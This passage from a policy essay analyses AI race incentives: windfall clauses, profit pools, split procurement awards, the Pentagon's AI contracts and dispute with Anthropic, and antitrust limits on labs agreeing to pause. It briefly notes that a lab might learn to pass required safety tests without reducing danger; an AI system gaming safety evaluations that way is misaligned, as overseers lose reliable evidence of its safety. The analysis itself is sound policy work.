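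The effect of competition also depends on how close the companies are to each other. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, compared patents and profit margins in British industries between 1973 and 1994. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of competition, a pattern known as the inverted U. They argue that fierce competition leaves evenly matched companies with little profit, so each tries hard to get ahead, but that it also gives a company that is behind little reason to catch up, because it would earn almost nothing by doing so.

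Suppose that a company earns 100 when it is ahead and nothing when it is behind. The table counts only immediate profits.

| Payoffs | Gain from pulling ahead of a level rival | Gain from catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Fierce competition: level companies earn 10 each | 90 | 10 |
| Mild competition: level companies earn 40 each | 60 | 40 |
| Mild competition, with the leader and laggard splitting 60/40 | 20 | 0 |

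Making competition milder slows companies that are level with their rivals but encourages laggards, whereas sharing the leader's profits discourages both. In AI, a policy that protected the profits of frontier labs could therefore speed up the labs just behind them. The historical pattern did not hold when Aamir Rafique Hashmi repeated the analysis with American data in 2013. He found that innovation fell slightly as competition increased.

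A company may also gain more from winning than the immediate prize. Neil Thompson and Jeffrey Kuhn (2020) identified patent races from applications that examiners had rejected because someone else had just claimed the same invention. According to Hill and Stein, Thompson and Kuhn found that winners went on to produce more inventions, especially ones related to the original patent. If success in AI also leads to further success, much of the gap between first and second place would remain even if companies shared the profits from one model.

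### Races and unsafe products

Patents and spending show whether companies hurry, but not whether their products become more dangerous. Evidence on safety comes from settings that each resemble competition among AI developers only in part.

One part of a race is the pressure to work fast. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) studied the deadlines by which the US Food and Drug Administration must decide on new medicines. Companies were more likely to later withdraw a drug for safety reasons if the agency had approved it just before the deadline. Agency staff disputed the data. The pressure also came from a deadline rather than a competitor, and it fell on the regulator rather than the companies developing the drugs.

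Competition for customers can also weaken safeguards for other people. Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) found that garages in New York State were more lenient in testing vehicle emissions when they had more competitors nearby. A driver whose car fails the test can go to another garage next time, while everyone breathes the pollution. The risks from AI are also shared, but the garages were not racing to invent anything.

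Individual cases link haste to danger more directly. Hill and Stein mention AstraZeneca's trial of its COVID-19 vaccine, in which some volunteers accidentally received half a dose, probably because of extreme time pressure. But the pandemic would have been a reason to hurry even without rival companies.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. In 2020, a US House committee concluded that pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect the aircraft's schedule. Boeing and Airbus sell nearly all the world's large airliners, so second place was worth a great deal, but Boeing could still lose enough sales to Airbus to make delay expensive. A high payoff for the runner-up may therefore not prevent haste if the winner still gets much more.

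A better payoff for second place might also make a trailing lab safer by giving it more money for safety work, even if it hurried just as much. Nancy Rose (1990) found that less profitable American airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly if they were small. This supports the idea only if a shortage of money caused some of the accidents, and poor management could explain both the accidents and the low profits.

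## Sharing gains and splitting contracts: what past schemes did

Second place pays well in airliners and medicines because of how those markets work. Elsewhere, companies and governments have divided gains on purpose, by pooling profits, sharing patents or splitting contracts among several suppliers. Hardly any of them were trying to slow a dangerous race, so their schemes provide better evidence about prices and supply than about safety.

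### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit by contract to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. Companies would sign while such profits were still unlikely. The obligation would work like an income tax, with brackets set as shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything higher.

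The world now produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so payments would begin at profits of about $120 billion. Anthropic's annualized revenue, $81 billion, is below that.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It would owe $488 billion a year. They calculate that if a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching this point, the promise would cost it about $650 million in expected present value, 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (The 10% discount rate they describe actually gives about $1 billion.)

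The low expected cost matters because American law requires directors to act in their company's interests, and courts judge a donation by what the directors could have expected when they agreed to it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause with the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which looked modest at the time but later earned him more than $5.3 billion.

They leave open who would hand out the money, but want distributors who spend it effectively, answer for their decisions and have the trust of both the public and the developers. They mainly want to support people who lose their jobs, reduce inequality, keep society stable and strengthen the norm that AI should benefit everyone, rather than slow a race.

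In this example, the winner keeps about $4.5 trillion instead of $5 trillion, and the loser still gets nothing from the race because the money goes to the public. As in the earlier models, the donations make labs more careful only if the labs value them. The table shows the effect of the same brackets if the money went to the runner-up.

| Winner's profits as a share of world output | Share of profits owed | Resulting split |
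|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 99/1 |
| 1.9% (the $5 trillion example) | 9.8% | 90/10 |
| 10% | 18% | 82/18 |
| 50% | 44% | 56/44 |

Even with the money redirected, the split would stay close to winner-take-all until one company earned a large part of the world's income. To reduce haste, a scheme would need higher rates that started much sooner.

### Paying a rival instead

In a *profit pool*, competitors put part of their earnings into a common fund and divide it. Three railways between Chicago and Omaha formed one, the Iowa Pool, in 1870. Each kept 45% of its passenger revenue and half of its freight revenue from the route to cover its costs, and the three shared the rest equally. If two AI labs each kept half of their profits and shared the other half equally, a 100/0 split of profits would become 75/25.

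The Iowa Pool lasted until the 1880s, when new railways reached Omaha and made the pool harder to maintain. In 1887, Congress banned railway pools, which shippers blamed for high prices. Customers of AI companies could make the same complaint.

Labs could also exchange shares. If each of two labs gave the other 40% of its equity, the owners of the losing lab would receive 40% of the winner's profits. Partial versions of this already exist. Google owned 14% of Anthropic, according to court filings in 2025, but Anthropic owned none of Google.

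A one-way stake makes only the company that holds it more careful. Suppose Google and Anthropic are the two labs in the first worked example, competing for a winner-take-all prize of 100. Google's owners would receive 100 if Google won and 14 if Anthropic won. The highest added risk of disaster that Google would accept falls from 16.7% to 13.1%, because it now has something to lose even when it comes second. Anthropic's other owners would receive 86 if Anthropic won and nothing if it lost. Their prize is smaller but still winner-take-all, so they would accept the same 16.7% as before. Both labs become more careful only if each owns part of the other.

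A *cross-licence* gives rivals access to each other's technology. Unlike a cash payment, it narrows the capability gap, but it can also weaken the incentive to develop whatever it covers. In 1955, American carmakers agreed to share patents on pollution controls without charging royalties. The Justice Department sued them in 1969 for using the agreement to delay those controls, and they settled without admitting the charge. If the accusation was right, the companies slowed down because none could gain an advantage from a better device. Labs that shared their capability research might slow down for the same reason, as Gan's model predicts. If they shared only safety research, they would spread its benefits but might do less of it.

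### Sharing patents

The best evidence on compulsory licensing comes from the American telephone monopoly AT&T and its subsidiaries, the Bell System. In 1949, the US government sued to separate AT&T from its equipment maker, Western Electric, which had more than 90% of the equipment market. The Department of Defense lobbied against a break-up, and in 1956 the case ended in a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order. AT&T had to license all its existing patents for free and stay out of other industries.

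*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) counts 7,820 of these patents, 1.3% of all patents in force in the United States. Over the next five years, other companies' inventions that built on them increased by 17%, measured by citations in later patents. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, established companies.

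AT&T's competitors in telephone equipment gained almost nothing. Watzinger and colleagues find no increase in innovation in that industry, although 42% of the patents related to it. AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so rivals could use the technology but had few customers. The second-place AI lab might have the same problem if it received a copy of the leader's model but the leader still controlled the software or cloud services that customers used.

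The decree mainly helped newcomers in other fields, which is a drawback if each additional developer creates its own hazard. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore credited the lawsuit with letting the commercial semiconductor industry "really get started".

The decree is also weak evidence on whether inventors become more patient when they expect to share, because AT&T had made its inventions before it agreed to license them. Afterwards, AT&T did less work that built on the licensed patents, but the drop was smaller than the increase among other companies. Watzinger and colleagues think AT&T reacted mildly because regulators already limited its profits. AI companies' profits are not limited in this way.

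Estimates from other settings vary widely. Watzinger and colleagues cite a 50% increase in follow-on work after courts invalidated patents, increases of 10–20% in biotechnology and chemistry, and no effect for gene patents. One chemistry study covers German patents that the US government seized during the First World War and licensed to American companies. Joerg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Petra Moser (2017) later found that German companies also patented more in the fields with licensed patents. A leader that loses its exclusive rights may therefore work faster to get ahead again.

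A voluntary patent pool had the opposite effect. In 1856, the main American sewing-machine makers combined their patents in the Sewing Machine Combination, which lasted until 1877. Ryan Lampe and Petra Moser (2010) found that both members and outsiders innovated less while the pool existed, and that the machines' speed, in stitches per minute, improved more slowly. Lampe and Moser count this against patent pools, but for a dangerous technology, slower innovation would be closer to what the public wanted. The pool's effect may have differed from that in AT&T's case because members shared future gains as well as existing inventions, while outsiders had to pay for a licence or risk a lawsuit.

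### Whether the winner would pay

The company that owed the most under a windfall clause would also be best able to avoid paying. In a critique written in 2020 and later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike imagines a signatory that earns $11 trillion in a year. It could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for that year alone. The $10 trillion figure assumes the company pledged nearly all its profits. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets and their forecast for 2060, it would owe about $1.7 trillion, which could still fund a very large legal effort.

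*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, considers what a court would do if the company refused to keep its promise. The company might argue that it should pay damages instead. The contract could state that the court should order the company to keep the promise, and courts are more likely to do so if the promise is to issue a special class of shares that the other side cannot buy elsewhere.

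Companies can also exchange shares before anyone wins, so a losing lab would already own part of the winner and would not have to wait for a voluntary payment. The winner could still try to dilute those shares or move its profits to another company, and shareholders' rights would offer little protection against a company that had become more powerful than the courts.

A company can also change a promise to share its gains long before the gains arrive. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI removed the cap and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company, with a right to more if the share price rose enough. The nonprofit got a more certain share but gave up its claim to nearly all of the returns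 if they turned out to be enormous.

Bova and colleagues are more optimistic about early withdrawal. In their model, companies that have signed a clause would rarely want to leave it after they learn who is ahead. However, their result covers only the period before the race ends, when the leader benefits from the clause because it makes rivals more careful. After winning, the leader no longer gets this benefit but still has to pay.

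Executives' interests may differ from their companies'. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit the managers of AI companies, giving them more power in practice than they would have under ordinary corporate governance. If so, shareholders would gain less from winning, while the chief executive, who decides how much to hurry, would gain more.

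### Who joins, and who stays out

The first company to sign an ordinary profit-sharing agreement takes a risk, because investors may prefer a competitor that hasn't signed. Requiring every competitor to sign, as Bova and colleagues propose, protects the first signatory but lets any single company block the agreement. Someone must also decide who counts as a competitor, and a new lab could appear the following year.

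An agreement among only some labs still reduces their incentive to skip safety work, but by less than an agreement among all of them. Suppose three evenly matched labs compete for a prize of 100, and skipping safety work raises a lab's chance of winning by ten percentage points, five from each rival. Without an agreement, a lab that skips the work raises its expected winnings by 10, ignoring the harm from any disaster. If all three labs share the prize equally, it gains nothing. If only two share equally, either of them gains 2.5 by skipping the work, because the pair takes an expected 5 from the outsider and splits it. The outsider still gains 10 by skipping.

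Foreign labs are the hardest to include. A Chinese company would have little reason to trust an American court to award it a share of an American company's profits, and either government might forbid the payment. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that spreading a windfall across countries could reduce international competition for the benefits of AI. That might calm governments that fear losing everything, but a government racing for military advantage would not accept money instead.

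### What splitting a contract does to the bids

A government can reward second place without the winner's cooperation by splitting its own purchases between suppliers. *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation* (Anton and Yao, 1989) models an auction in which two suppliers know each other's costs and each bids one price for the whole contract and another for part of it. The buyer then chooses the cheapest combination.

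Suppose that filling the whole contract would cost one supplier 100 and the other 110. If each made half, it would cost the first 45 and the second 50, or only 95 in total, because neither would have to strain its factories. The table compares a winner-take-all auction with the split most profitable for the suppliers.

| | Winner-take-all | Split award |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of production | 100 | 95 |
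| Price the buyer pays | 110 | 115 |
| Profit of the cheaper supplier | 10 | 15 |
| Profit of the other supplier | 0 | 5 |

In the winner-take-all auction, the cheaper supplier wins by bidding just under its rival's cost. In the split auction, both suppliers ask 115 for the whole contract, and their prices for the two halves, 60 and 55, also add up to 115. Neither would gain by undercutting the other. If the cheaper supplier took the whole contract at just under 115, it would earn just under 15, and if the other supplier did so, it would earn just under 5. In both cases, that is no more than the supplier earns from its half.

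Production is therefore cheaper, but the buyer pays more. Anton and Yao call these outcomes cost-efficient and strongly collusive, although the suppliers never need to speak to each other. In Anton and Yao (1992), *Coordination in Split Award Auctions*, suppliers do not know each other's costs. Either can still prevent a split by asking a very high price for its part, so each has to leave the other enough profit to make cooperation worthwhile.

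The buyer may accept the higher price to keep the second supplier. If that supplier had to spend 3 on developing its product, it would stay out of the winner-take-all auction because it could expect no profit there. The remaining supplier could then charge as much as the buyer was willing to pay. If that were 150, the split would save the buyer 35. *Split-award procurement auctions with uncertain scale economies* (2009), which tests a later model on bids for an American defence contract, also finds conditions in which the buyer and both suppliers are better off with a split.

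In the example, the split adds 5 to both suppliers' profits and leaves the gap between them at 10, so it works like a guaranteed minimum. If two evenly matched labs were bidding for this contract, each would gain as much as before from raising its chance of being the cheaper supplier by ten percentage points. But each would also have more to lose, so the highest risk of disaster it would accept for that better chance would fall from 16.7% to 9.1%.

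### Fighter engines and spacecraft

In the 1970s, the US Air Force bought the engines for its F-15 and F-16 fighters only from Pratt & Whitney. The engines tended to stall and wore out quickly, which was particularly dangerous in the F-16 because it had only one engine. The Air Force paid General Electric to develop an alternative, and in February 1984 it gave General Electric 75% of the next year's order and Pratt & Whitney 25%. The Air Force set new shares every year, and Pratt & Whitney's share rose to nearly half in the following round.

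The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, testified in 2007 that over the first four years the Air Force had saved almost 30% on buying engines and about 16% on operating them, compared with its original estimates. These savings do not contradict Anton and Yao, because the Air Force had previously faced a single supplier and the split increased competition. A buyer that replaced a highly competitive winner-take-all auction with a split might pay more.

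Reliability also improved. Pratt & Whitney produced a more durable version of its engine, and both companies offered warranties. But the Air Force divided its orders based partly on durability and support, so the companies had to compete on both. The case is evidence that a second supplier can make a product safer when the buyer can observe faults and reduce the next year's order. It is weaker evidence that the payment for second place alone had this effect.

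NASA chose two companies in September 2014 to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's contract was worth up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX's up to $2.6 billion. SpaceX first carried astronauts in May 2020. Boeing first did so in June 2024, but its Starliner capsule had thruster failures and helium leaks, and NASA returned it to Earth empty. Its two astronauts came back in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

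Having two suppliers clearly protected NASA's supply of flights. If it had chosen only Boeing, it would have depended on Russian spacecraft for years longer. But a supplier that knows the buyer wants two can ask for more money. NASA's inspector general found in 2019 that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million more than its fixed prices, partly to keep the company as the second provider.

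The effect on safety was mixed. The astronauts had a safer way home because a competing capsule existed. Yet Boeing flew a crew in a capsule with unresolved thruster problems, even though it was four years behind SpaceX and had a contract for several flights. In February 2026, NASA placed the flight in its most serious class of mishap. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the goal of having two providers had influenced engineering and operational decisions. A buyer determined to keep a runner-up in business may therefore overlook faults it would otherwise act on.

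A government can also change its mind about paying for second place. The Pentagon cancelled an alternative engine for the F-35 fighter in 2011, after spending about $3 billion on it. A company that expects such a reversal has less reason to rely on the reward for second place.

### Vaccines from several makers

By mid-August 2020, the US government had ordered Covid-19 vaccines from six companies or partnerships, at least 100 million doses from each, before any of them had finished a large trial, so a maker that finished second or third would still have a buyer. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech received emergency authorisation on 11 December 2020, and Moderna followed a week later. Pfizer reported $36.8 billion in sales of its vaccine for 2021 and Moderna $17.7 billion, a split of about 67/33.

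The orders worked well as insurance. Sanofi and GSK had to restart part of their development after disappointing results in December 2020, and Novavax did not receive American authorisation until 2022, but the other makers supplied enough doses. The orders did not lead the makers to compete on price. The government paid Pfizer about $19.50 a dose and Johnson & Johnson about $10, because it wanted as many working vaccines as possible.

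On 8 September 2020, the heads of nine companies promised not to seek approval for their Covid-19 vaccines until a large clinical trial had shown that they were safe and effective. The nine included all the makers with American orders. Two of those makers also paused their trials when volunteers fell ill, AstraZeneca in September and Johnson & Johnson in October. AstraZeneca's American trial was on hold for more than six weeks.

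Several facts suggest that the orders were not the main reason for the promise, though a flatter prize curve ought to encourage such promises. Merck, the only one of the nine without an American order for its vaccine, signed too. Many people feared that President Trump would push for approval before the November election, and a vaccine that the public distrusted would have been hard to sell. The companies also promised little more than regulators already expected. In October, the Food and Drug Administration told makers to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose, which ruled out authorisation before the election whatever the companies had promised. Fear of lawsuits is a less likely explanation, because American law protected the makers from most of them.

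Several competitors never joined. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before its large trial, and China had begun giving vaccines to soldiers and essential workers. The nine companies kept their promise anyway. Russia and China could not take the companies' main markets, because American and European regulators would not have accepted a vaccine on such evidence. An AI lab that waits has no such protection, because customers in most countries can start using a competitor's model the day it is released.

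### The Pentagon's contracts with AI labs

The US military has tried something similar with AI. In July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of records obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to combat. On paper, the prize curve was flat, because all four contracts had the same ceiling.

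The contracts had equal ceilings, but the military still came to depend on one supplier for its classified work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that it had been "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's, and called this a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The arrangement broke down over safeguards. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using them for "all lawful purposes". In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain. On 1 May, it announced agreements to use AI from eight other companies on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (War Department, *Classified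 Networks AI Agreements*). SpaceX by then included xAI (July letter from Senator Warren's office, 2026).

The department says it uses several vendors partly to avoid depending on one. Michael's explanation was that the industry's leader changes every month, perhaps every week. Neither reason concerns making the labs less hasty. The list also shows how a split award can encourage new companies to enter the market, since it includes Reflection, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a newer startup backed by NVIDIA.

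By September 2026, about 90% of the classified work had moved away from Anthropic. At the end of August, the Pentagon had added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its general AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

The Pentagon made the designation under two different laws, and the courts have split over it. In August, a judge in San Francisco struck down one version, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In November, Morse judged that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive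 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### How much public money it would take

Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) finds significant growth in federal AI contracts, but the contracts of 2025 were tiny compared with the labs' other income. A $200 million contract is worth less than one day's sales at Anthropic's current revenue rate. OpenAI's annual rate is about $11 billion lower, so giving a contract of that size only to OpenAI would close less than 2% of the gap, and giving one to each lab would close none of it.

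Government decisions can matter far more to a lab than the value of the contract. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before its planned sale of shares. The government also ordered military contractors not to do business with Anthropic, but the San Francisco judge blocked the order. Exclusion on this scale could undo any reassurance that a split award gave, because a lab that thought it might lose its place over a disagreement would not treat the second prize as secure.

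*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes records showing that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". In the dispute with Anthropic, the appeals court's majority thought it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A model that rarely refuses orders may have been tested as thoroughly as any other, but a lab that saw Anthropic lose its contracts over safeguards would be unlikely to conclude that the government rewards caution.

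### Paying for safety instead of rank

A government could instead pay any lab that met a safety standard, whatever place it finished in. Suppose first place is worth $11 billion a year more than second, like the current gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that skipping safety work raises a lab's chance of coming first by ten percentage points. Skipping it is then worth an expected $1.1 billion a year, before counting losses from any disaster.

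If the government halved the gap by giving the second lab $5.5 billion a year, skipping the work would still be worth $550 million to a lab. If it instead paid each lab $1.1 billion a year for doing the full work, neither would gain by skipping it, and the total cost would be $2.2 billion a year. Paying for safety is cheaper here because the payment has to match only the expected gain from skipping the work, which is a tenth of the gap. The sums would be much larger if labs were competing for control of technology far more capable than today's.

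Some vaccine buyers have paid only for products that met a set standard. The US government agreed to pay Pfizer for doses of its Covid-19 vaccine only after the vaccine was authorised or approved. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to companies that would supply poor countries with a pneumococcal vaccine meeting set standards. Each supplier's share of the money depended on how many doses it agreed to deliver. GSK and Pfizer both qualified in 2010, and money remained for later suppliers.

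These buyers could rely on clinical trials and regulators with decades of experience. No comparable test can yet show that a very capable AI system is safe, so a lab might learn to pass the required tests without reducing the danger. A buyer could change the tests without notice and hold back part of the payment until a system had worked safely for a year or two. But losing that money would be a weak penalty for a lab that expected to win the whole market in the meantime.

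## Antitrust and access to compute: what they do to the value of second place

Governments can also change the value of second place by limiting what a leading company may do to its rivals. Antitrust law does this, though its aim is to protect competition rather than safety. Choi and colleagues note that several competition authorities have published reports on AI models, but none has systematically studied how competition affects AI safety. The table shows the likely effects of four antitrust tools.

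| Tool | Runner-up's payoff | Capability gap | Number of competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking mergers | Removes the chance of a buyout | Stops the leader from absorbing a rival's staff and technology | Keeps it from falling |
| Limiting exclusive deals | Raises it by opening up customers | Little direct effect | May raise it |
| Requiring companies to share data or connect their products | Raises it | Narrows it | May raise it |
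| Restricting agreements between rivals | Prevents some profit-sharing | Prevents some sharing of technology | Stops rivals from paying one another to leave |

### Mergers and exclusive deals

A buyout can partly compensate a lab that has fallen behind. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of one such lab, Inflection, and agreed to pay it about $650 million, mostly to license its models. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the deal as a merger and cleared it. If regulators blocked such deals, more labs would stay independent, but a trailing lab could no longer count on being bought.

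Suppose a leader and a runner-up would earn 75 and 15 as competitors, while a merged company would earn 100. The merger creates an extra 10. If the two split this evenly, they get 80 and 20, and the gap between them is still 60. If the runner-up gets all of it, perhaps because other companies want to buy it too, the gap falls to 50. If the leader gets all of it, the gap rises to 70. A ban on mergers therefore flattens the prize curve only if the leader would have got more than half of the extra 10.

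Exclusive deals more predictably widen the gap in value between first and second place, because they let the winner shut the loser out of the market. Limiting contracts to one year makes each prize smaller, but labs then have to compete every year and may feel pressure to have a new model ready for each round of bidding.

### The Google search case

In August 2024, the American judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in online search, partly by paying phone makers and browser companies for exclusive placement. In September 2025, he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban the payments altogether, but ordered it to share data with competitors. The case began in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, but Mehta's ruling also covered AI chatbots. He reasoned in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025)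 that Google should not be able to use the same tactics for its AI products.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) bars Google from requiring a phone maker to install the Gemini chatbot in order to get Google's app store or any other Google app. It also bars Google from paying a phone maker to reject a competitor's chatbot. Agreements that pay for the placement of Google's search or AI products must end within a year.

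Google must also give "qualified competitors", at marginal cost, a list of the web pages in its search index and data on how people use its search engine. The list includes details such as when Google last visited each page. The usage data includes the links people click, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. Google does not have to share its algorithms or trained language models. Qualified competitors can also license Google's search results for five years, using them for up to 40% of their American queries in the first year and a smaller share later. To qualify, a company must meet security standards, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete. It must renew its status every year, which Mehta expected to be easy for OpenAI.

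These terms make chatbot companies without their own search engines more valuable, and they could attract new ones. They do much less to narrow the gap in AI technology, because competitors can use the data only to serve their own users and, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn, may not train large language models on the search results. If close races are dangerous, it is useful to raise these companies' value without doing much to close that gap. But the remedy does not move money from first place to second in AI, because it takes from Google, whose monopoly is in search, and could give to OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies.

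The remedy has also been slow. It took effect in February 2026, but MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that Google had not had to share any data, because nobody had settled the privacy safeguards or decided which companies qualified. That month, Mehta refused to suspend the sharing requirements during Google's appeal, since sharing was still months away. According to MLex (2026), he told the Justice Department to give 45 days' notice before any competitor got access, so that Google could ask again for a suspension.

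Both sides have appealed. Google's *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* argues that sharing would endanger users' privacy and discourage competitors from building their own products. This second objection is weaker because the limit on search results falls over time, so competitors know they will lose this help. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* goes further, calling for a sale of Chrome and arguing that Google is using the profits and data from its search monopoly to dominate AI as well. The two sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want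 DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

An AI lab deciding how much to hurry this year could hardly rely on a remedy that takes more than five years. Court-ordered break-ups look even less dependable. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, American agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies. A rule that applied before anyone won, such as a general ban on exclusive deals for AI products, would do more to change what labs expect.

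### Cloud companies' stakes in AI labs

Some companies already own part of their competitors. Google, for example, owns a stake in Anthropic. Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI when OpenAI reorganised in 2025, and a few weeks later agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received shares, rights to some of the labs' revenue and varying degrees of influence over them. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, make it harder to switch to another cloud company, and give the investors sensitive information about the labs. The UK's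 competition authority examined the same three partnerships and decided that none qualified for a full merger investigation.

A company that owns a stake in a rival loses less by finishing second to it. Google owns shares in Anthropic, and its cloud business adds to this effect because Anthropic would probably rent more of Google's chips if it beat Google. The shares weaken Google's incentive to beat Anthropic, but they carry no votes, so they don't give Google control over how fast Anthropic works.

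The same incentive can weaken ordinary competition. Suppose a price cut would raise Google's own profit by 5 and lower Anthropic's by 40. With a 14% stake in Anthropic, Google would also lose 5.6 on its shares, so it would keep its price high. Regulators cannot easily remove this effect on prices and keep the effect on safety, because an owner of both companies has less reason to take business from either, whether by lowering prices or by skipping safety work.

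The terms of an investment can also reward speed. The news aggregator gentic.news reports that Google will invest up to $40 billion more in Anthropic, with $30 billion of it depending on performance milestones. If Anthropic can reach those milestones sooner by hurrying, the money gives it a reason to do so, even as owning shares in Anthropic makes Google more patient.

The Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies as part of its search case. It dropped the demand in March 2025, saying that a ban on such investments could have unintended consequences. Anthropic had argued that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money and would help its larger competitors. The sale could therefore have weakened a smaller lab and, by ending Google's stake in it, given Google more reason to beat it.

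### When sharing or slowing down is illegal

American law prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, which means they accept no justification.

Profit-sharing between competitors can violate antitrust law. In 1940, two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, the *Star* and the weaker *Citizen*, agreed to set prices together and divide their combined profits by a fixed formula. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1969, partly because pooling profits gave each paper less reason to compete for readers and advertisers. A runner-up share could raise the same problem because it is meant to weaken the same kind of incentive.

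A single company that promises part of its profits to charity faces much less antitrust risk. But Bova and colleagues' proposal, in which a windfall clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, would look much more like an agreement between rivals. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examine how several proposals for cooperation could conflict with European competition law, including the windfall clause and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and to help it instead. European law can permit an agreement that restricts competition if the companies show that it produces benefits, shares them fairly with consumers, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place.

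Courts commonly judge joint ventures by the rule of reason, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*. Two labs that built one system together and shared its profits would therefore have a stronger antitrust defence than two labs that kept competing and pooled their profits. A joint venture between the leading labs would still face scrutiny. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), for example, propose presuming joint research ventures legal only if they would not create a monopoly or duopoly.

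An agreement to slow down could be even riskier legally. Anthropic said in 2026 that it would expect to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026) then warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts might treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, which is usually illegal per se. He compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a safety test and other labs stop work on similar ones. Letting each lab decide for itself carries little legal risk but gives little reason to expect the others to stop. A binding agreement carries the most legal risk. A middle option, in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend. The features that make a pause credible, such as monitoring and penalties, also help prove that an illegal agreement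 exists.

A pause might also be illegal under the rule of reason. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. Even so, a lab's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

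Agreements about safety measures are easier to defend under antitrust law than agreements about speed. According to Gan, the White House accord of September 2026 commits Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia only to safety controls and audits.

### Whether to allow an exemption

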